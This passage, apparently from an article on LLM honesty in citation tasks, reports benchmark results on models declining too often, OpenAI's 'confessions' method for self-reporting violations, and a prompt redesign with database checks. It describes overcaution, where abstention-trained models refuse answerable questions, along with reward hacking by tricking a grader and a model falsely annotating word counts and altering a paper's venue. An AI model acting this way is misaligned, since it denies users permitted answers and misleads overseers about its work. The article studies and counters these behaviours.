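The main risk of letting models decline is that they decline too often. *DeclineCraft* measures this with 700 questions that the available documents answer. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, correctly declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, versus 35.7% for the ordinary model it came from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Two other abstention-trained models also declined more answerable questions than their original models.

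The same trade-off appears without special training. With thinking off and documents supplied, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. With thinking on, it declined 73.7% and attempted 96.0%. A test that counted only false answers would rank the first setting higher, even though it produced fewer correct answers.

### Confessions after the answer

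A model might also report its own violations afterwards. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, the *confession*, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the main answer.

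In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without getting the counts right, then admitted the failure in its confession. Averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess it in 4.4% of cases.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model might earn more reward by confessing honestly, even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more on average. If a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one still earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time, which is likely when the model can point to the trick it used.

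Confessions reveal a problem but don't prevent it, and they depend on the model recognising what it did. OpenAI found that almost all missed violations occurred when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised its mistake. A confession might therefore expose the false Autoformer venue if the model had knowingly altered it, but a model that wrongly believed the paper had appeared in the IEEE journal could honestly report that it had followed every instruction.

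### A redesigned journals-only prompt

The prompt below combines several of these remedies. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

> I need up to 10 journal articles about time-series transformers. A shorter or empty list is fine. Conference papers and preprints do not qualify, but you may include well-known ones if you label them correctly. For each paper, give the title, authors, year, venue, venue type ("journal", "conference", "preprint" or "unknown"), volume, issue and pages, in that order. Write "unknown" for anything you cannot recall and "not applicable" for anything the venue does not use. Never change a venue to make a paper qualify. After the list, set the status to "complete", "partial" or "none recalled", based on what you could recall, not on what exists. Use the comment field for any doubts. Return everything as one JSON object.

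The status comes after the list because a model writes in order and can judge the list better after writing it. The comment field replaces Niimi's ban on explanations. The instruction not to change venues is probably the weakest part, since a similar instruction did not prevent fabrication in Seifi and Seyfi's study.

A program would then look up every paper and compare its venue with the databases.

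| Model's entry | Database | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformers, *International Journal of Forecasting*, journal | Same venue | Keep |
| Informer, AAAI proceedings, conference | Same venue | Show separately as a conference paper |
| Autoformer, *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, journal | NeurIPS proceedings | Correct the venue and show separately |
| An invented survey, *IEEE Access*, journal | No matching paper | Withhold until a person has checked |
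| A real paper, plausible journal | Paper found, venue missing | Mark as unconfirmed |

To find out which changes matter, researchers could add them to Niimi's prompt one at a time, with reasoning off and on. They should first run the prompts without the lookup step, which could hide whether the model itself had become more truthful. For each version, they would count the false venues and the true journal articles. If a prompt reduced the number of false venues only by making every list shorter, their share of the list would stay the same. If the model left out uncertain records, that share would fall.
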